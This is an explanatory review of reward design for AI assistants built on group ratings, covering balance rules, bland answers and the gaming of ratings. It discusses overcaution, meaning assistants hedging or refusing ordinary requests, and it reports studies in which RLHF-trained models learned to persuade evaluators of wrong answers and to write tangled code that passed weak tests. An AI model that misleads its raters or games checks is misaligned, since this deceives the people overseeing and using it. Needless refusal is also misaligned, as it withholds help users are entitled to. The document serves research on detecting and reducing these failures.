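One objection to maximum equal approval is that it gives a side with 10 per cent of the public the same influence as a side with 90 per cent. Stray and colleagues regard this as a protection for minorities, but note that a developer could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size. The opposite objection is that treating both sides equally preserves existing inequalities of power. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities are often the less powerful side, that favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people dispute which side has more power. These are good reasons to start from equality, though the last would also count against correcting a real imbalance.

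#### Groups that reject every compromise

Under the worst-off-group rule, a group that dislikes every reasonable answer can control the result. Suppose a third group, C, gives Q an approval of 0.05 and gives 0.15 to T, an answer that flatters its views. A and B both give T 0.20. The rule picks T, which lowers approval by 0.45 in both A and B and raises it by 0.10 in C. Maximum equal approval also picks T, because T is on the frontier and has the smaller spread.

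A less absolute rule, such as the geometric mean, prevents this. The geometric mean of the three approvals is about 0.28 for Q and 0.18 for T, so Q wins. A developer could also count only groups above a minimum size, though that wouldn't help if C were large. Stray and colleagues would generally include any position with enough supporters to create a recognisable controversy, even a dangerous one, because factions shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence. Someone has to decide where that exception applies, because it can't be determined from approval ratings.

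### Agreement is not truth

A rule that rewards broad approval could teach an assistant to treat popular beliefs as true. The forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, whose writer says they have no expertise in AI, raises the concern that training on community feedback would suppress unpopular ideas along with harmful ones. Majorities have often been wrong, and someone who has reached an unusual conclusion may want help developing it. For example, a person who believes that eating meat is wrong should be able to reason from that premise without defending it in every conversation.

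Part of the reply is to limit the rule's scope. Stray and colleagues apply it to disputes over values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, not to questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The rule also suits requests for an overview better than requests for help with a particular line of thought. The vegetarian has asked for reasoning from a premise, so the other side's opinion of that premise is irrelevant.

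However, values and facts are hard to separate. An answer about a carbon tax will probably include claims about its effect on emissions and prices. Stray and colleagues hypothesise that raters from each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for later research to test. They also cite evidence that people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed reporting as biased against them, so a rater may object just as strongly to an inconvenient truth. As with bridging, an answer can still score well if it repeats an error that both sides share.

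A developer can reduce the danger by checking accuracy before measuring approval. Suppose a balanced answer on the carbon tax contains a false statistic that both sides like, and scores 0.65 with each. Correcting the statistic lowers both scores to 0.60. Maximum equal approval would select the false version unless fact-checkers had already removed it. Checking accuracy first prevents high approval from making up for a false claim, at least when fact-checkers can settle the claim. The forum post suggests rewarding a model for saying when a claim is contested and for presenting opposing views fairly, without rewarding any particular conclusion. That would help with claims fact-checkers can't settle, where the assistant should report the disagreement and the evidence on each side.

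## Bland and evasive answers

An answer can be accurate and acceptable to every side without being much use. Suppose a resident asks an assistant to argue for more cycle lanes in her city. The assistant might make the same three points it gives everyone else (sameness), spend half the answer on motorists' objections she didn't ask for (hedging), or decline to take a side (refusal). People call all of these bland, but they can occur separately. For example, an assistant could compare time to a river in every poem without hedging, or hedge differently each time. Finding sameness requires many answers to the same request, while a single answer is enough to show hedging or refusal.

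### How balance can remove substance

A reward based on several groups' approval discourages anything that one group dislikes. Suppose a short answer on rent control gets 0.60 from both supporters and opponents. Adding a study that helps the supporters' case raises their approval by 0.05 but lowers the opponents' by 0.10, because people dislike unwelcome evidence more than they like welcome evidence. Adding a study that helps the opponents' case does the reverse. With both studies, the answer scores 0.55 from each side, so training would favour the short answer without them. The Pareto condition, which discards any answer that both sides like less than another, would also discard the more informative answer.

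In their RLCF proposal, Li and colleagues warn that AI-written notes could converge on an "optimally inoffensive" style. They worry that such notes would devalue more expressive human writing, and that AI drafting tools could flatten the style of the people who use them. Whether answers become bland depends on how strongly raters penalise unwelcome evidence. If each study lowered the score by only 0.04 among raters whose side it counted against, the fuller answer would score 0.61 with both groups and win. In PARETO, raters on both sides approved of answers that set out each side's arguments, so a model trained on balanced approval wouldn't necessarily become vague.

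### The preference for familiar text

Ordinary preference training can narrow a model's answers even when no groups are in conflict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour text that resembles what they have read before. Psychologists have found that people like things they have met often and tend to judge easily read text as truer. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward for an answer y as

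r(y) = true quality(y) + α·log π_0(y)

where π_0(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, and α measures how strongly raters favour typical text.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and calculated how probable each answer was under two base models. The more probable, or typical, answers tended to have higher helpfulness scores, with α at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other (both ±0.07). The pairs were matched only on correctness, so the typical answers may also have been clearer or more complete, in which case part of α reflects quality rather than bias.

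Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π(y) ∝ π_0(y)^γ · exp(true quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good answers have the same quality term, so training raises each one's starting probability to the power γ and rescales. Suppose a model tells three equally funny jokes 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3 and the shares become 78, 17 and 5 per cent. Halving β makes γ 5 and raises the first joke's share to 92 per cent. These values are illustrative. The HelpSteer estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they measure typicality per token (a word or part of a word) rather than for the whole answer.

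To find out when variety disappears, Zhang and colleagues also had versions of Tülu 3 70B from successive stages of training continue poems. They converted each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and defined diversity as 100 per cent minus the average similarity between embeddings. Diversity was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 per cent after training on example answers, and 10.8 per cent after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining diversity, but about 70 per cent of the total loss came earlier, during training on example answers. Changing the reward would not prevent that earlier loss, though some of it is a benefit, since base models often wander off the subject.

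Training on examples doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers can be more or less varied than the texts it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can correct either error. However, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models told to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94 per cent of calls. The paper traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

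Much of the lost variety can be recovered by changing the prompt. A model given the story opening "Without a goodbye" wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Zhang and colleagues then asked for five answers at a time, each with an estimated probability. The new stories included a friend's curt email, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables. With this prompt, the fully trained Tülu model scored about 30 per cent for diversity on poems. People rated the diversity of jokes on a four-point scale, giving 1.83 with the ordinary prompt and 3.01 with the new one. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of that gain came from asking for a list.

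### Similar answers from different models

Combining assistants from several companies won't add much variety if their answers are similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and had each model answer each request 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two models from the same developer produced the same sentence.

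These scores make the answers look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and a rough length even when their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas, such as one answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61 per cent of the pairs that Jiang's team measured. The models do repeat ideas, but a score of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

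Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 metaphors about time, written by 43 of the models in the original study. A river appeared in 90 per cent of them. However, answers about time were unusually repetitive compared with those on the other eleven topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Researchers would need human answers to the same prompts to tell whether models are less varied than people. Schaeffer's team collected a small set but didn't use it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

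Reward models may add to the repetition. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating among answers of similar quality. If a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers higher, training will favour that answer even though people don't prefer it. The weaker correlation doesn't necessarily mean that reward models judge similar answers less accurately, though, because correlations usually fall when answers vary less in quality, even if the models' errors stay the same size.

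### Partisan language before and after alignment

A model that gives bland answers about politics may still have plenty of political content inside it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta had trained on example answers and preferences. In earlier work, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. For the new paper, she gave both versions 84 sentence openings and measured where their activity fell along that direction.

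The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.235, while the Instruct model's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with an argument that access was a right, and "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster. The Instruct model's output described abortion as a complex and sensitive topic and offered arguments from both sides.

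Tam then shifted both models' internal activity towards features associated with partisan tweets. The base model's text became partisan, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. But in her earlier work, pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction had reversed its stance on some prompts. She concludes that alignment training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's writing without removing it.

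The study covers one small model, which Meta trained without reinforcement learning. Tam also warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, because she found the direction in the Instruct version. Still, her results and the story experiment suggest that a bland answer is poor evidence that a model can't give a more substantive one. Restoring substance could also restore partisanship. Tam suspects that a conversation revealing the user's politics might be enough to bring it back, though this study doesn't test that.

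One of Tam's non-political examples also shows some hedging. The base model continued "The best way to cook a steak is" with advice to sear the meat and finish it in the oven. The Instruct model called it a matter of personal preference and listed several methods. Tam treats the two replies as similar, which is fair for the cooking advice, but only the base model recommended a best way.

### Rewards for novelty and variety

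To keep RLCF from producing uniform notes, Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style, framing or line of research. They don't give a formula, but a simple one would multiply a note's difference from earlier notes by a weight and add the result to its predicted bridging score. The table shows three invented notes.

| Note | Predicted bridging score | Novelty | Reward with weight 0.1 | Reward with weight 1 |
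| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe and familiar | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Sound, with a fresh approach | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| Nonsense | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

The fresh approach scores highest with the small weight, but nonsense scores highest with the large one. A developer could prevent this by counting novelty only for notes with a predicted score above 0.4, roughly the threshold X uses for showing a note.

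A model could also earn the bonus by expressing the same idea in unusual words. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety more than doubled, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. A novelty reward therefore needs to compare what answers claim or propose, as well as how they are worded.

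*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several other methods, which change the training data or objective. DivPO selects training answers that are both good and rare, while a method by Chung and others gives unusual answers more weight. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, and Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many valid outputs. All of these methods aim to make answers less alike, so a model trained with them could still hedge.

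### Political Consistency Training

A reward can also discourage hedging and refusal directly, by requiring an answer to be helpful before it earns much credit for balance. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this condition in their method, Political Consistency Training, described in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They were concerned about unequal treatment that is hard to see in any single answer. For example, GPT-5.5 listed many harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

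In one test, a model describes how good or bad each subject is in 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. A language model then judges the answers in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use equally favourable rhetoric. Helpfulness consistency is the average helpfulness of the individual answers, so a model that refuses both requests scores badly even though it treated them alike.

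The training prompts were of two kinds and covered about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the model's answers to both kinds.

- "Tell me how good X is", or how bad, tests whether the model will do what the user asked. The judge scores helpfulness from 0 to 5, and the reward runs from −4 for the least helpful answers to +2 for the most.
- "Tell me about X" tests balance. The judge compares the answer with two examples that Gemini wrote in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. An answer midway between them earns 4 balance points, one a step to either side earns 2, and one at either end earns 1. The judge also awards helpfulness points, with 0 for a broken answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 3 for real substance. The reward is the balance points multiplied by the helpfulness points.

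An assistant asked to "Tell me about the minimum wage" might say only that people disagree and that both sides have good points. Or it might explain the effects on pay, jobs and prices, but spend a little too long on the benefits.

| Answer | Balance points | Helpfulness points | Added | Multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Substantive, with a slight slant | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

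If the developer added the points, the answers would tie and training would not favour the substantive one. Multiplying the points gives the substantive answer a higher score. An answer that is both balanced and substantive scores highest under either rule (7 by adding, 12 by multiplying), but a model may seldom write one early in training. Adding can also work if helpfulness has enough weight. For example, doubling the helpfulness points would give the bland answer 6 and the substantive one 8.

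Multiplying the scores for helpfulness and balance also means that a zero for helpfulness makes the total zero. A garbled reply with no political slant would get 4 points if the scores were added, the same as a substantive but strongly slanted answer, but it gets zero when they are multiplied. Phan and colleagues say this gives an unhelpful answer zero however balanced it is. Under their published point values, however, only broken answers get zero. Balanced fence-sitting still gets 4 points, more than the 3 for a substantive answer with a strong slant. To rule out fence-sitting, a developer would have to give it zero for helpfulness too.

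The trained model was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. GPT-5.5 judged the results so that the same model didn't both guide the training and evaluate its outcome.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |
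| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, instructed to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Claude 3 Opus shows why the test needs both measures. Of the models tested without this training or any added instructions, it had the highest sentiment consistency but the lowest helpfulness. Instructing Claude Opus 4.7 to be even-handed, with text that Anthropic uses in its own app, raised its balance by about 12 points but lowered its helpfulness by about the same amount. Training improved Qwen on both measures. When three other language models judged the answers, Qwen still had the highest average across the two measures, although the strictest judge scored its sentiment consistency at only 45.2 per cent.

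On a separate public test of even-handedness, the training cut Qwen's refusals from 4 per cent to zero, but the share of answers that included unrequested opposing arguments rose slightly, from 39 to 43 per cent. A developer who tracked only refusals would have missed these caveats.

These results come from language-model judges, so they don't show that people found the new answers fairer or more useful. The main test also includes the "Tell me how good X is" wording used in training, which probably makes the helpfulness gain look larger than it would be on unfamiliar requests. Comparing results before and after training also doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the points.

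People may also disagree about what counts as balanced. The midpoint between two slanted accounts may be wrong if the evidence favours one side, and some of the paired subjects may not deserve equally favourable treatment. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that any asymmetry in Gemini's examples would carry over to the trained model, and they haven't tried examples written by people. They suggest adapting the method to sycophancy, with one example that flatters the user and another that contradicts them.

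### When plain answers are better

Many requests call for a predictable answer. Someone who asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol should get the same figure as everyone else, in words that are easy to check. When Jiang's team sorted real requests to GPT-4, about 26,000 allowed several good answers and 8,800 allowed only one. The larger group overstates the demand for variety, because 24 per cent of it consisted of requests to explain a concept, and those users may have wanted a standard explanation. Zhang's argument also applies only to answers of roughly equal quality. When one answer is better than the rest, training is supposed to concentrate on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful responses.

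Whether sameness matters also depends on who is affected. The river metaphor is usable for any one student, but a teacher who receives it from thirty students may be dissatisfied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance could improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Ratings of single answers would reflect the improvement but not the repetition.

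Researchers could measure the harm from hedging by giving people a task. They would write a direct and a hedged version of an answer, with the same facts in both, and randomly assign each person one version. They could then record how long people take to decide, how often they ask a follow-up question, and whether they can state the best argument on each side. If people who read the hedged version are slower and no better informed, hedging has made the answer less useful, even if people rate both versions equally.

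A developer could measure how much individual users lose when everyone gets the same answer by having the same people rate several answers to each request. Suppose the most popular answer to a request for a wedding toast averages 4.0 out of 5, while people rate their own favourites 4.4 on average. Giving everyone the popular toast then lowers the average rating by up to 0.4 points. Picking the highest of several noisy ratings exaggerates this gap, so people should choose a favourite on one day and rate it again on another. If the gap were large for toasts but close to zero for explanations of photosynthesis, the developer could reward variety only in toasts.

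Measuring the harm to a group requires an experiment on whole groups. Researchers could assign some school classes to write with an assistant and others without one, then compare the quality and variety of the finished work. If somebody supervised the writing, the classes without an assistant would provide the human baseline that Schaeffer's team couldn't obtain.

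## Gaming of ratings by models and by raters

A reward signal based on ratings can mislead developers even when training works as intended. The model may learn to write answers that convince raters without being correct, or raters may report opinions they don't hold to steer the model. Fact-checking tools can help honest raters whom a model has fooled, but they don't stop raters from deliberately misreporting their opinions.

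### Polish and apparent evidence

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking" in their RLCF proposal. A model rewarded when raters find its fact-checking notes helpful could learn to write notes that sound neutral and read well, whether or not they are accurate. More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot.

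Whether this works depends on how often raters check. Suppose a rater opens a note's links one time in five. When she checks, she approves accurate notes and rejects false ones. When she doesn't, she approves 90 per cent of polished notes and 60 per cent of plain ones. Overall, she approves 72 per cent of polished false notes and 68 per cent of plain accurate ones. If she checked more than about 23 per cent of the time, she would approve plain accurate notes more often than polished false ones.

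A polished and accurate note would get 92 per cent, so training should favour accuracy whenever the model can write such a note. The danger is greatest when the model can't find the right answer but can still argue well for a wrong one.

### An experiment on persuasion without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and the other to people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, a second model wrote code and earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this reward because people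 in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

They then paid 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge answers to 250 questions per task. Some answers were written before training and some after, and the judges were not told which were which. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

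| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in share of answers approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' overall error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

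After training, the reading model produced more believable made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for its wrong choices. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

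In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the training program had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimated that this left 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. In the rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

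Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Arena version with a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full passage, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluation.

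In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replies that truncation is common in popular training software and that hiding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to read it. On that reading, the experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has access to the truth, but it is weak evidence that ordinary preference training has the same effect.

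The programming result looks more secure. Truncation affected about a third of the problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

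### Errors that every group shares

A politically mixed panel protects against some convincing errors, mainly those that favour one side. Suppose one note misuses a statistic in a way that helps a party. The party's supporters approve of the note 90 per cent of the time, but its opponents check it more closely and approve only 20 per cent of the time, so the note scores 0.55, the midpoint between the groups. Another note misreads a medical trial in a way that helps neither side. Both groups approve of it 90 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.90. Training on these scores would discourage partisan errors but not technical ones, and the model's remaining mistakes would be those the panel was worst at noticing.

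Community Notes has this weakness because it relies on agreement between contributors, whereas professional fact-checkers try to establish what the evidence shows. Augenstein and others draw this distinction in work that Mohammadi and colleagues review. They also note that many contributors lack the specialist knowledge needed for complex posts, and that people who have it may never see the post. Adding raters from each political side would not help with the misread trial, but a single rater of any political view who knows how to read a trial report would.

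### How one rater can move the result

Raters can also distort a reward signal deliberately. Suppose five people say how readily an assistant should criticise a user's plans, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The fifth rater wants the result as close to 6 as possible.

| Fifth rater's report | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (honest) | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 (exaggerated) | 4.8 | 4 |
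| 0 (opposite of her view) | 2.8 | 3 |

Suppose one of five raters honestly rates a response above both the mean and the median. If the developer uses the mean, this rater can bring the result closer to her own view by exaggerating, which gives the others a reason to exaggerate too. If the developer uses the median, the rater gains nothing by exaggerating, because raising her rating leaves the median unchanged and lowering it can only move the median further from her view. But the median ignores how strongly raters feel, and any three of the five could still control it by acting together.

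Misreporting becomes more powerful when answers differ in several ways at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two answers that differ in two features, here called detail and warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth. A developer who adds up the raters' benefits chooses A, which totals 1.0 against 0.75 for B.

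Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. A's apparent total falls to 0.5, so B wins. The first rater's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, because a rater can gain influence by appearing worse off than she is.

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case in which a single strategic rater reduces the average benefit almost to zero, however many honest raters there are. This happens when the honest raters have mild preferences and the strategic one claims the strongest preference the method allows. The example shows that even a large honest majority is not guaranteed to outweigh a strategic rater, though real training sets would rarely be so lopsided.

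#### The price of removing the incentive

A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters may deliver as little as 1/k of the average benefit that the best policy would provide. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under that theorem, if there are three or more possible outcomes, a fixed voting rule that nobody can manipulate must always choose the same voter's favourite. In a group of ten, if that voter's favourite answer is worthless to the other nine, the group may get about a tenth of the benefit it could have had.

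To avoid this loss, they add assumptions and use a method based on medians.

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's choices, with a range of uncertainty around the weight that the rater gives to each feature.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across the raters.
3. Choose the policy that performs best under the least favourable weights within the remaining uncertainty.

The method assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the policy can adjust each feature independently. For instance, the policy must be able to make answers warmer without making them less detailed. Each rater must also have compared a wide enough range of answers, including poor ones, because a rater who lies could push the policy towards any of them.

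Under these assumptions, a rater can still gain something by lying, because the method estimates weights from a limited number of choices. The possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of the order of

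√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

The assumption that features are independent also means that the best policy pushes each feature as far as it will go in the direction of its median weight, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If 60 per cent of raters slightly prefer jokes and 40 per cent strongly dislike them, the assistant will joke as much as it can. The theory also covers only reward models that add up a short list of known features. The reward models that developers use for language models don't work this way, and the features of an answer aren't always independent, since making it shorter usually changes how much detail it contains.

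### Coordinated ratings in public systems

A company or its supporters could try to raise the rank of the company's model on Chatbot Arena by voting for it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports simulations in which coordinated votes raised a model's rank. Votes in contests between other models also raised its rank, so an investigator who examined only the suspected model's contests could miss part of the manipulation. A developer who fits a reward model to Arena votes, as Wen's team did for one of theirs, would also train on any dishonest ones.

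Feedback inside a product is vulnerable because so few people give it. If users attach a heart to one reply in a thousand, as Meta's did, a subject with 50,000 replies a month attracts about 50 hearts. Sixty people who agreed to reward one kind of answer could outnumber all the other raters. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, 2 per cent of users were enough to change a model's behaviour, even without coordinating. A developer could ignore reactions on subjects with few ratings, but would then learn less about unusual requests.

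Community Notes offers better evidence because X publishes its scoring code and ratings. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the code on simulated ratings, which let them compare the algorithm's decisions with each note's true helpfulness. When every rater scored every note, the algorithm withheld 1.3 per cent of helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it withheld more than 40 per cent, even when all the raters were honest.

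They then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes down. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, every note the system published was unhelpful. Groups making up 5 to 20 per cent of raters could also suppress notes with a particular slant. These results come from artificial raters and depend on assumptions about how people judge notes, so the exact percentages may not apply to X.

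Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, studied the opposite aim, getting a poor note published. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. The scoring formula infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a group of accounts can pretend to hold different views and then fake agreement across the divide. The researchers simulated this on recent notes, using real data from X. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7 per cent of the notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. None of the notes that scored low enough to be classed as unhelpful could be lifted over it with so few.

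Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. With the raters' positions held fixed, the formula fits a straight line through their ratings, and the score is the line's height at the neutral viewpoint. If nearly all the raters are on one side of that viewpoint, a low rating from the far end of that side can tilt the line so that it is higher at the neutral viewpoint.

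The simulation covers only the core formula, and X has other safeguards. Publishing a note also attracts new ratings, which can cause a poor note to be withdrawn. The researchers did not manipulate any live notes, and X added a defence before they published the paper.

### Careless raters and raters who delegate to AI

Some raters have no agenda but click quickly. If 80 per cent of careful raters prefer the better of two answers, but 20 per cent of all raters choose at random, the recorded preference falls to 74 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 points. Random clicks therefore weaken the signal without reversing it. A shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, is more harmful because it adds a bias.

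Other raters may give the task to an AI model. Their ratings may look consistent and well argued, but raters who use the same model will make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes do not average out in a larger panel, which is also a problem when raters have talked to one another. If 40 per cent of a panel uses the same model, and everyone else's errors are independent and of similar size, even a huge panel is no more reliable than about six independent people. The developer would also be training on an AI's preferences while believing that the ratings came from people.

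### Defences and their costs

#### Rater reputation

Community Notes removes raters whose judgements often disagree with the final outcome. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, this filter worked well when fewer than about 10 per cent of raters were dishonest. Above roughly 12 per cent, dishonest raters shifted the outcome, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable. The filter can also exclude honest raters with minority views, which adds to the pressure to conform that Alimohammadi and colleagues described.

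X also looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. It can drop their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them to see how much the score changes. A separate check leaves out the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. These methods don't require anyone to agree with the majority, but volunteers who follow the same news and hold the same opinions may look coordinated. The most active raters may also be the most experienced.

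#### Random assignment

Dishonest raters have much less power if they can't choose what to rate. Suppose a group controls 1 per cent of eligible raters and the developer picks 20 at random for each answer. The group will make up three or more of the 20 for only about one answer in a thousand. Assigning raters may also reduce errors. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, errors were lower when raters scored notes from the opposing side more often than notes from their own.

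X has adopted a version in which contributors can still rate whatever they like, but X recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it asked for. It withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note under the core formula alone would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts. If only 1 per cent of accounts could influence a given note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

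A developer with a paid panel can assign raters at random from the start. Randomly assigning outside raters to users' own conversations raises the same privacy problem as any outside panel. Those raters also lack some of what the user knows, such as whether the advice suited her circumstances.

#### Audits against verified items

A developer can mix in questions with known answers to find careless raters. If each question has two options, a rater who clicks at random has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least eight of ten right, while a careful rater who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance. Raising the pass mark to nine would stop nearly all the random clickers but also reject about a quarter of the careful raters.

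Developers can also use questions with known answers to audit the model. Wen's evaluation measured how often people approved of wrong answers before and after training. If that rate rises while accuracy stays flat, the developer should suspect that the model has become more persuasive. Reliable answers are expensive because they often require specialists working without a time limit. Such audits also work badly on questions of value. A strategic rater can answer the factual items honestly and misreport her views elsewhere, and a developer who treats a contested opinion as the right answer will remove raters who disagree.

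#### AI help for checking claims

Li and colleagues suggest having one AI model criticise a note's sources and reasoning while another defends it, with a human rater deciding between them. This could expose technical errors that every political group would miss. It could also introduce new shared errors if the models have the same gaps in knowledge, and a confident verdict may sway a rater who can't assess it. Showing raters the relevant passage beside the claim leaves more of the judgement to them than recommending a score does.

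Developers need to test such tools on errors that arise during ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had identified faulty code nearly perfectly when a model was deliberately trained to produce it. The method did little better than guessing on code from their own model, which had not been deliberately trained to produce faulty code.

#### Payment for honest reports

Payment can encourage effort when the right answer is known, but it can also reward raters for overstating their confidence. Wen's programming evaluators earned $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75 per cent confidence, the payments were $4 and $2. An evaluator who thought she had a 60 per cent chance of being right would therefore expect $5.80 from reporting full confidence and only $3.20 from reporting 75 per cent. The researchers chose these payments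 to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against treating the reported confidence as a true probability.

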